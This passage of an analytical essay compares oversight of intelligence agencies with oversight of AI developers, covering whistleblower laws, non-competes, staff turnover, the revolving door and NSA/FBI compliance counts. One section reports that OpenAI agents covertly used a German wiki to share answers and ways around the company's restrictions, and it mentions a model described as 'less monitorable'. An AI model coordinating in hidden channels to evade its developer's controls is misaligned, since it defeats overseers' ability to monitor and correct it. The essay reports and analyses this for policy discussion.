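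The Verizon order leaked in June 2013, which the government confirmed, showed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Snowden had no lawful way to publish it. He could have complained to an inspector general or to the congressional intelligence committees, but the committees already knew about the programme.

On 14 June 2013, nine days after the first article, prosecutors charged Snowden with theft and two offences under the Espionage Act. He flew from Hong Kong to Moscow, and Russia made him a citizen in 2022. In 2020 a federal court ordered him to give up more than $5 million from his memoir and speeches because he, like Snepp, had not submitted them for review.

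Snowden also took many documents that had little to do with the phone records. The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that most of the 1.5 million documents he removed did not concern anyone's privacy, and that many described military and intelligence programmes of interest to hostile governments. Someone who thinks the public needed to see the Verizon order could still find this troubling.

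### What AI staff can lose

AI developers make their staff sign confidentiality agreements and can sue over a breach. They can also sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which gives immunity to someone who confidentially tells a government official or a lawyer about a suspected legal violation, but not to someone who tells a reporter. Stealing a trade secret can be a federal crime with a ten-year maximum sentence, the same as for one count under the Espionage Act. But prosecutors must show that the accused meant to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and a person warning the public about a danger rarely has that intent.

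Dismissal is a more likely punishment. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes an early case, the 2024 firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Some staff resign before speaking out. According to 10News, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published his resignation letter on X in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". A CIA officer who wanted to publish a letter about the agency's work would have to send it to the agency first.

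Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI were in a position more like Snepp's. OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which they earn, or "vest", over several years. On 17 May 2024 Vox reported that departing staff would lose their vested equity unless they signed an agreement never to criticize the company. The agreement also prohibited them from mentioning that it existed. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, it applied to criticism based entirely on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, refused to sign. His stake was nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

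The next day, Sam Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, with his signature, that allowed OpenAI to do so. On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI began telling former staff that it would not cancel their equity and would release them from the non-disparagement terms. Altman later said the company had removed both provisions, according to CapEdge.

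Press reports led OpenAI to change its policy in less than a week, without action by a court or regulator. This was a fairly easy case because a former employee could show a reporter the contract, and OpenAI could abandon the policy without losing much. A company could lose far more by delaying a model because an employee thinks the tests were inadequate.

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They asked the companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They accepted that staff should protect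 trade secrets, but wanted them to be free to go public where no adequate channel existed. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) also describes their demand that staff be protected when they raise concerns publicly as well as internally.

That September a Senate subcommittee heard from several insiders, including former OpenAI researcher William Saunders. According to Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, the witnesses said staff needed to know whom they could talk to, including in the media.

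### Whom the whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of that law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent these employees from making such reports. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

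SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover contractors, or an engineer who finds a problem while working on something else. It also protects only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the employee or the problem. The company can fire an employee who gives the same information to a reporter.

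Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Sayidali and colleagues object to the law's "catastrophic" threshold because someone who notices an early sign of danger may not be able to connect it to 50 deaths. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, his office said it protected whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks. In the law's defence, California already protected any employee who reported a suspected legal violation to the government. SB 53 extended protection to warnings about dangers that break no law, and the safety staff it covers are the people most likely to see the evidence. This should help officials, but not journalists.

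No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and the employer, but not to journalists. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. None of these proposals had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

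Congress has given federal civil servants more protection. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a television reporter that his agency planned to remove marshals from overnight flights despite a warning about hijackings. The agency dropped the plan, and fired MacLean three years later when it discovered that he was the source. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the Whistleblower Protection Act could protect him, because an agency regulation, not a statute, prohibited the disclosure. The Act does not cover employees of the CIA, the NSA or similar agencies.

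| Law | Whom it protects | Telling officials | Telling the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence whistleblower laws | Staff of the CIA, NSA and similar agencies | Yes, through approved channels | No |
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most other federal employees | Yes | Yes, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release |
| California's SB 53 | Safety staff of frontier AI developers | Yes | No |
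| Proposed AI amendment to the defence bill | Employees and contractors of AI companies | Yes | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers who report breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | Yes | Yes, under certain conditions |

The European conditions resemble what the Right to Warn letter asked for. A worker may go public if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, or if the worker has good reason to think the breach puts the public in imminent or manifest danger. But many of the people who know most about frontier models work in California.

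### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents began using a German wiki as a message board, and the public did not find out until September. OpenAI had given the agents timed research tasks on the web. The agents discovered they could edit DseWiki, an almost abandoned site for programmers, and used it to share answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Most of the early dates below come from the timeline in Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

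| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and removes them as spam |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 22 June | Activity stops, apart from a short burst on 1–2 July |
| Late August | Outside researchers find the posts |
| 4 September | Reuters publishes the story |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms it |

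The public therefore learned about the posts 103 days after they began and 74 days after they mostly stopped. It is less clear when OpenAI found out. The Reuters article that broke the story, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter), cites two people who said that officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. The researchers suspect that OpenAI knew in June. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports their finding that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI.

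The moderator saw the posts within ten days, but had no reason to connect them with a frontier developer. Congress was asking OpenAI directly, but on 2 September Casar (2026), a Democratic representative from Texas, complained to Altman that the company had still not said how often its models had gained unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI's reply to his earlier questions had mentioned "training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, without describing them. On 4 September, news reports described some of these activities. The European Commission had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

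Employees and researchers at the Nightingale Collective both helped break the story. The researchers were looking for rogue agents on old kinds of website that an agent could edit. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* points out that nobody had tipped them off. But their evidence against OpenAI was circumstantial. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use.

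Reuters' sources said that OpenAI knew, which the researchers could not learn from the web. Four people also told Reuters that investigators who wanted to look into the agents' behaviour more widely had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Three days later, Nolan cited Reuters for comments from employees who said that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, but the Reuters article contains no such comments. Claims from anonymous sources can easily grow in this way because readers have no document to check them against.

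OpenAI explained its silence by saying it had treated the wiki as an example of misalignment, similar to ones it had already published, and not as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* finds the distinction reasonable and adds that the incident does not clearly fit the reporting categories of the EU's code of practice. So OpenAI may not have broken any reporting rule, and the public might never have heard about the incident without the researchers and Reuters.

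Once the story was published, others could build on it. Volunteers soon found more sites that the agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). On 9 September Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, sent Altman a list of questions. In the first, he cited an unnamed OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while", and asked for a list of them all. A week later OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which contained a voluntary policy on disclosing such behaviour and six reports covering the previous six months.

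This is a respectable result for the press, but it depended on outside researchers. Although at least two insiders were willing to talk to Reuters, no article appeared until the researchers had found the evidence.

### Finding the source

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

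The three fired employees give a different account. Korbak says his job was to communicate with METR, and that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he did so. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email, which it had given her access to for recruiting. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all three deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information. They also say the company's statements about them have left colleagues "afraid to speak".

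OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. An employee thinking about calling a reporter can be deterred without knowing, because if OpenAI did dismiss people over messages to an outside researcher, it would probably be no more tolerant of messages to Reuters.

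Companies can also look for sources through the courts. In 2025, during its litigation with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project. Johnston wrote on X that the subpoena amounted to a demand for a list of everyone his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring, including every journalist, former employee and congressional office (Fortune, 2025). California law gives journalists themselves good protection. In 2006 an appeals court there refused to let Apple obtain the emails of websites that had published details of an unreleased product, even though Apple said the details were trade secrets.

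The government has stronger tools than AI companies for finding journalists' sources. In 2013 the Associated Press learned that the Justice Department had secretly obtained two months of its journalists' phone records while looking for the source of a story about a CIA operation in Yemen. An AI company can't issue its own subpoena to obtain such records secretly.

### What a reporter can check

Reporters are good at finding out what a company decided, who objected and what went wrong, because several people usually know and some have documents. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported employees' complaints that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of a new model. Five senators then demanded an explanation, according to Whistleblower Network News. In 2026 the *New York Times* reported that two employees had warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach.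 The House Democrats included that in their letter.

Even simple facts about how a company is organized can be hard to establish. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). But a few more interviews with employees could probably establish who still assesses those risks.

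The abilities of an unreleased model are much harder to check. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, Reuters reported that researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Its sources connected the letter to a project called Q\*, which could reportedly solve school-level mathematics. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge soon cited a source who said the board never received one. Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, still cited the Reuters story in a letter to Altman the following year. The project seems to have been real, since Reuters later linked it to OpenAI's work on models that reason step by step, but no reporter could have tested whether it was dangerous.

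Sources do sometimes get such things right. On 1 September 2026, The Information reported concerns about how hard Astra was to monitor. When OpenAI launched the model two days later, it acknowledged that Astra was "less monitorable", as Blumenthal noted. The public could trust the report once OpenAI confirmed it, but the company might not have done so if it had kept Astra for internal use.

Journalists who cover intelligence have the same trouble with claims about what a secret programme can do. In September 2002 the *New York Times*, relying on unnamed American officials, reported that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for rockets.

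Snowden could give reporters a court order that proved the NSA was collecting phone records. An employee of an AI developer could hand over a safety test, but a reporter would still have to decide whether the test was any good. The surest way to check would be to run the model. If the model was unreleased, a source would have to give the reporter access to the company's systems or a copy of the weights, and leaked weights could let anyone run a dangerous model.

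## What staff carry from one firm to another

People who leave an AI developer all take what they know to their next job, often at a competitor, though most never speak to a reporter. Former intelligence staff also know plenty that would interest outsiders, but they have far fewer places to use that knowledge.

### Leaving an intelligence agency

A security clearance is the government's permission to see classified information. Its holder can often keep it when moving from an agency to a contractor, a private company that does secret work for the agencies. Snowden worked for the CIA, then for Dell and Booz Allen Hamilton, which both had NSA contracts. These moves brought him no closer to anyone who could use his knowledge to check the NSA, because his new employers depended on the agency for business and he still had to keep its secrets.

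Technology companies hire intelligence staff too. The *Washington Post* reported in January 2018 that the NSA had lost several hundred hackers, engineers and data scientists since 2015. They could use their skills in a new job, but could not tell the employer about the secret programmes they had worked on. The rival services that would want to know how the NSA chooses its targets are foreign. In 2021 three former intelligence and military operatives agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve criminal charges over hacking work for the United Arab Emirates. The next year Congress restricted staff in sensitive intelligence posts from working for foreign governments for 30 months after they leave.

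### Non-compete agreements in California and Britain

In a non-compete agreement, an employee promises not to join or start a competing business for some time after leaving. Many American states enforce these agreements if the terms are reasonable. California rejected that approach in 1872, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Contracts in restraint of trade* (2023). Its code voids any contract that restrains someone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business", with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court refused to add an exception for narrowly written clauses.

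Many employers kept putting void noncompete clauses in their contracts, and staff who didn't know the law might have obeyed them. The committee cites an estimate from the state's attorney general that about 45 per cent of businesses still did this. California has since made it unlawful to include such a clause. Under section 16600.5 of the state's *Business and Professions Code*, an employer may not try to enforce one even if the employee signed it and worked in another state. An OpenAI researcher in San Francisco can therefore resign and start at Anthropic the next day.

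Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where moving to another firm can take much longer. British courts enforce a non-compete if the employer shows it is reasonable. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) estimates that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, typically lasting around six months. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that DeepMind's clauses keep some staff from joining rivals for months after they quit. Some senior researchers face a year of garden leave, during which the company keeps paying them but gives them no work.

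Garden leave could delay a move to an overseer as well as to a rival. Someone on garden leave is still an employee, so they usually can't start another job, even at the AI Security Institute, the British government's centre for testing models. An ordinary non-compete clause would probably not prevent that move, because the institute does not compete with DeepMind.

On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on non-competes but gave no details of how it would work (Crane, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, favours a ban for staff below a salary threshold and a time limit for those above it. Most DeepMind researchers would presumably be above the threshold, so at best they would wait less time before joining a competitor. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects companies to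 respond to any ban with more garden leave.

### Suing over what new staff know

A Californian employer can still sue if former staff take trade secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok model to take to OpenAI. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had poached staff and encouraged them to steal. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI had pointed to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

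xAI asked for six months to investigate further, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). Lin refused. In June she dismissed xAI's amended complaint without letting it try again. MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her view that asking candidates about their previous work is "a routine part of the hiring process".

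Even if xAI's lawsuit had gone further, the company would have had to show that OpenAI received and used its secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains how hard it is to prove that a particular stolen file or method affected a frontier model. When the US government prosecutes a leaker, it doesn't have to prove that anyone used the information, because the disclosure itself can be the crime.

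Staff who copy files still take a serious risk. Anthony Levandowski took files about Google's self-driving cars before he joined Uber, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. Someone who leaves with only what they remember faces much less risk. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California appeals court refused to assume that a person doing a similar job for a competitor would inevitably use the old employer's secrets.

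### How many people move

The best recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports how many people in these roles each company hired for every one who left. The table lists these figures beside older ones from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm. SignalFire counted how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

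| Company | Hires per departure (Zeki Data) | Staff remaining after two years (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |

Fast growth raises the number of hires per departure even if people leave at the same rate as before. Zeki Data's growth figures allow a rough correction. Research and engineering staff have grown by about 152 per cent a year at Anthropic and 97 per cent at OpenAI. If both companies grew at those rates in 2025, then for every 100 such staff at the start of the year, the number who left was

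Anthropic: 152 ÷ (22 − 1) ≈ 7

OpenAI: 97 ÷ (5.7 − 1) ≈ 21.

OpenAI was losing people about three times as fast as Anthropic, and many of them may have gone to Anthropic. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. The ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1, although DeepMind was a larger company with more people to lose. More recent figures from Zeki Data show that 25 per cent of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

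Neither source includes a count of people who left over safety concerns. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about large cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Most of these people probably moved out of ordinary ambition, but their moves still spread knowledge of how each developer works.

### What movement does for oversight

Employees who disagree with an AI developer's leaders can leave together and start their own firm, as Anthropic's founders did. In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. Several colleagues went with him, including Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of the GPT-3 language model. They disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to develop AI safely, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic to pursue their own approach.

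In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to tests of what its models could do. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. California's SB 53 now requires every large developer to publish one. Anthropic shares the credit with METR, which had helped develop the idea, and with governments that were also asking companies for such policies. But Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, could show that a company could adopt the policy and still compete, which is more persuasive than urging a reluctant boss to try it. Frustrated NSA staff don't have this option, because they can't leave to found a competing agency.

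A critic who can find another job also has less to fear from speaking out. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month. By contrast, Thomas Drake, who had raised concerns about the NSA, ended up working in an Apple store.

The possibility of leaving can also give staff who stay more influence. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best researchers are so scarce that they have enormous leverage over their employers. Greg Brockman dropped a planned further donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, a campaign network he had helped to launch and some researchers had attacked in public. OpenAI staff say they also helped to push the company towards supporting regulation. They may be claiming too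 much credit, since OpenAI says its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology, and executives also faced a public backlash.

Overseers and independent evaluators can hire people who have worked inside frontier AI developers. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, also came from OpenAI. People with this experience know which tests a developer could have run and which of its answers sound evasive.

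Intelligence overseers also recruit insiders. Daniel Jones, who led the Senate committee's investigation of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme, had worked for the FBI. Unlike them, an AI regulator has to outbid the developers or find people who care about something other than money. Curi reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, while most US federal salaries stop below $200,000. Federal officials also generally can't work on matters that affect their own investments. A recruit with OpenAI shares would have to sell them or stay away from OpenAI's cases, the ones the recruit understands best.

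### When the critics leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how departures can make an organization worse. People who are unhappy with an organization can leave ("exit") or complain and try to change it ("voice"). Hirschman had seen exit fail to improve Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. Economists usually expected the loss of customers to give a business a reason to improve, but the government covered the railway's lost revenue. The customers who cared most about good service were the first to switch to trucks, so the railway also lost the people who would have complained loudest.

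Hirschman's main examples were customers and members, but the argument also fits employees. Suppose that 40 of a developer's 100 safety researchers think it is careless. Half of those 40 leave for a rival, and the developer fills the 20 vacancies with people of whom only one in ten shares the critics' view. The number of critics is now

40 − 20 + 2 = 22.

The share has fallen from 40 to 22 per cent, though no one has changed their mind and the company is no safer. Managers may even take the quiet as a sign of improvement.

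When critics leave a careless developer, the industry could become more dangerous even if they all find good jobs at more careful companies. A single careless developer can cause a catastrophe, so concentrating cautious people elsewhere may be worse than spreading them across the industry. However, a careless developer that loses many skilled people may fall behind, which would reduce the danger. OpenAI stayed at the frontier after losing Amodei's group in 2020 and Leike in 2024.

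Hirschman argued that loyalty keeps some people from leaving at once, which gives their complaints time to work, and that the threat to leave then makes managers listen. But people who stay can also be ignored. He described officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to see them as the resident dissenters and discounted their objections as predictable. Intelligence agencies seem more exposed to this problem than AI developers, since their internal critics have no rival agency to join.

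Judging by Curi's account of OpenAI's researchers in 2026, staff there still criticize the company even after earlier critics have left. Rapid hiring may bring in new critics to replace them. Some departures also encourage remaining staff to speak up. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns.

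### Knowledge that stays in the industry

OpenAI announced Amodei's departure without mentioning a disagreement over safety. It said only that the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". The founders knew why they had left, and people across the industry could ask them, but the public had to wait for later interviews. A new employer generally has no duty to report what its recruits say about a rival, and may prefer to keep quiet if it does the same things itself.

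Staff also carry methods for making models more capable. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) relays a report that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later generations of AI. A regulator who hopes that staff moves will spread good safety practices should expect methods for improving capability to spread at least as fast.

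Developers can respond to departures by sharing less information. The Department for Business and Trade warns that employers might react to a ban on non-competes by restricting what they share internally. Nolan describes a related change at DeepMind, where a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo now delay some papers so that competitors can't benefit from them. An engineer who sees only one part of a project can take less to a rival, but can also tell a regulator less. Intelligence agencies limit what each employee can see in much the same way.

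### Officials who may want a job in the industry

Officials also move from government to AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, four months after he stepped down as director of the NSA. Neither move is evidence of favouritism in office. But an official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it, and that reason is stronger when only a few companies need the official's skills.

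Research on other agencies gives mixed results. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues found that among 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the prospect of private work was generally associated with tougher enforcement, perhaps because winning hard cases impressed future employers. Lawyers based in Washington, however, showed some signs of leniency. An AI regulator that mostly evaluates models in private may resemble the patent office more than the SEC, since outsiders would find it hard to tell a lenient evaluation from a fair one.

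Intelligence agencies have the same problem with staff moving between government and industry. Mike McConnell directed the NSA, worked for Booz Allen, returned to government as director of national intelligence and then went back to Booz Allen. US law limits how former officials may lobby their old departments, but usually lets them take jobs in industry. A long ban on regulatory staff later working for developers would be stricter, but it would also deter the researchers an AI regulator most needs to hire, because few of them would give up their careers for a short spell in government. Publishing evaluations, or having a second team repeat them, would make leniency towards developers easier to spot without deterring those researchers.

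## Counting rights violations and measuring capabilities

A surveillance overseer usually checks whether an agency broke a rule that protects people, and counts the breaches. AI regulators receive incident reports too, but they often have to assess what a model could do, even if nobody has used it that way yet.

### Breaches at the NSA

An internal NSA audit from May 2012, leaked by Snowden, counted compliance incidents, meaning recorded breaches of the rules on what the agency may collect, search or share. It lists 546, 588, 777 and 865 incidents in four successive quarters, or 2,776 in a year (NSA, 2012).

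Few of these incidents look like deliberate snooping. In the final quarter, 586 of them involved "roaming", in which a legitimate foreign target's phone turned up in the United States, where stricter rules apply. According to the memo, such incidents were largely unpreventable because the agency often cannot tell that a target is about to travel. Another 115 were improper database searches. Human error caused 85 of those, including 55 searches with overly broad terms and 17 typing mistakes.

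The memo attributed the final quarter's increase to roaming by Chinese travellers visiting family for the Lunar New Year. A blog post, emptywheel's *The Biggest Math Organization in the World Has a Simple Arithmetic Problem*, points out that roaming incidents fell from 669 to 586 on the memo's chart. But the chart also seems to contain a mistake. For the earlier quarter, it shows 692 collection incidents under the executive order that governs most foreign surveillance, while the memo gives a total of only 601 under that order. The cause of the increase is therefore unclear even from the internal document.

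The NSA's director of compliance, John DeLong, replied that the agency made about 20 million searches a month, so its errors were "parts per million" (ABC News' *NSA* (2013)). For improper searches in the final quarter, the rate was

115 ÷ (3 × 20 million) ≈ 2 in a million.

That is impressive if the auditors caught most of the bad searches, but the memo does not say how many they missed.

The count is also a poor measure of how many people the incidents affected. The NSA kept about 3,032 files of phone records beyond the five-year limit, each with an undisclosed number of calls, and counted this as one incident. Gellman (2013), in *NSA broke privacy rules thousands of times per year, audit finds*, reports that the audit covered only the NSA's facilities in the Washington area. He also describes a programming error in 2008 that confused Washington's area code, 202, with Egypt's dialling code,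 20, and led the NSA to intercept a "large number" of calls from Washington. The NSA decided it did not have to report them because it had taken only metadata, such as the numbers and times of calls. The count also excludes Americans' conversations with lawful foreign targets, because the NSA breaks no rule when it picks them up.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

The FBI receives a small part of what the agencies collect under Section 702. It may search this material for an American's name or email address if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Justice Department lawyers review the searches and report breaches to the surveillance court.

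An April 2022 court opinion, which the government released in May 2023, described more than 278,000 improper searches, according to *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* (Broukhim and Jovanovic, 2023). *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2025) gives examples from 2020 and 2021, when FBI staff searched for people arrested during the 2020 protests, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. A "batch" tool let staff run thousands of names at once, so one bad decision could produce thousands of breaches.

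A low number could look suspicious too. The FBI once reported that over three months it had made no searches for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime. The court said the claim "strains credulity".

Until 2021, the FBI's systems searched Section 702 data unless the user opted out, and some staff did not know they were searching it. The FBI then reversed the default and required a written reason for each search for an American and a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. CDT's *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023), from a civil liberties group, still estimated more than 8,000 improper searches in 2022. Congress wrote many of these reforms into law in April 2024 and added others. Over the following year, Justice Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches for Americans and found 127 improper, a compliance rate of 98.6 per cent. Of the 127, 49 lacked a lawyer's approval,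 37 were improper only because of a typing error, and 18 lacked a sufficient factual basis.

Counting had worked rather well. Overseers could see which mistakes were common, and the FBI changed the software and procedures that produced them.

But the FBI had not counted every search. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter tool that let agents pick an American from a list of a foreign target's contacts and read their messages. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so it kept no count and probably did not get the required approvals. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* says the department then took several months to decide whether using the tool counted as a search. The FBI disabled the tool in early 2025, but the department's lawyers do not have the data to check how agents used it.

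| Year | Reported FBI searches for Americans | Why the figure is hard to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Systems included Section 702 data by default for part of the year |
| 2022 | About 200,000 | Users now had to opt in |
| 2023 | 57,094 | The FBI began to count roughly the number of people searched for, not the number of searches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Leaves out searches with the filter tool |
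| 2025 | 7,413 | Leaves out searches with the filter tool |

The problem may be continuing. *FISA Section 702* (2026), a Brennan Center brief that argues for requiring warrants, cites press reports about the court's secret March 2026 opinion. According to these reports, the FBI has used another such tool, and the NSA and CIA have used similar ones. In a letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026) said that the opinion describes "serious abuses". Eight days after the ruling, the government published a compliance rate of 98.9 per cent in *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), but that rate covers only searches that the FBI itself had identified as searches for Americans.

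*Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026), written for a digital rights group, reported that the law behind the programme expired on 12 June 2026. EPIC, which is suing to obtain the March opinion, says the court's order is now the only legal document keeping the surveillance going. Congress is considering whether to restore the law.

### Whether a lawful programme is a good idea

Even a complete count of violations would not satisfy Margo Schlanger, a law professor at the University of Michigan. In *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2014), she argues that the agencies and their overseers ask "Can we (legally) do X?" but neglect "Should we do X?" She calls this "intelligence legalism", in which surveillance rules have the status of law, courts enforce some of them, and lawyers gain influence. She accepts that it was a useful correction to the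 lawlessness the Church Committee had exposed.

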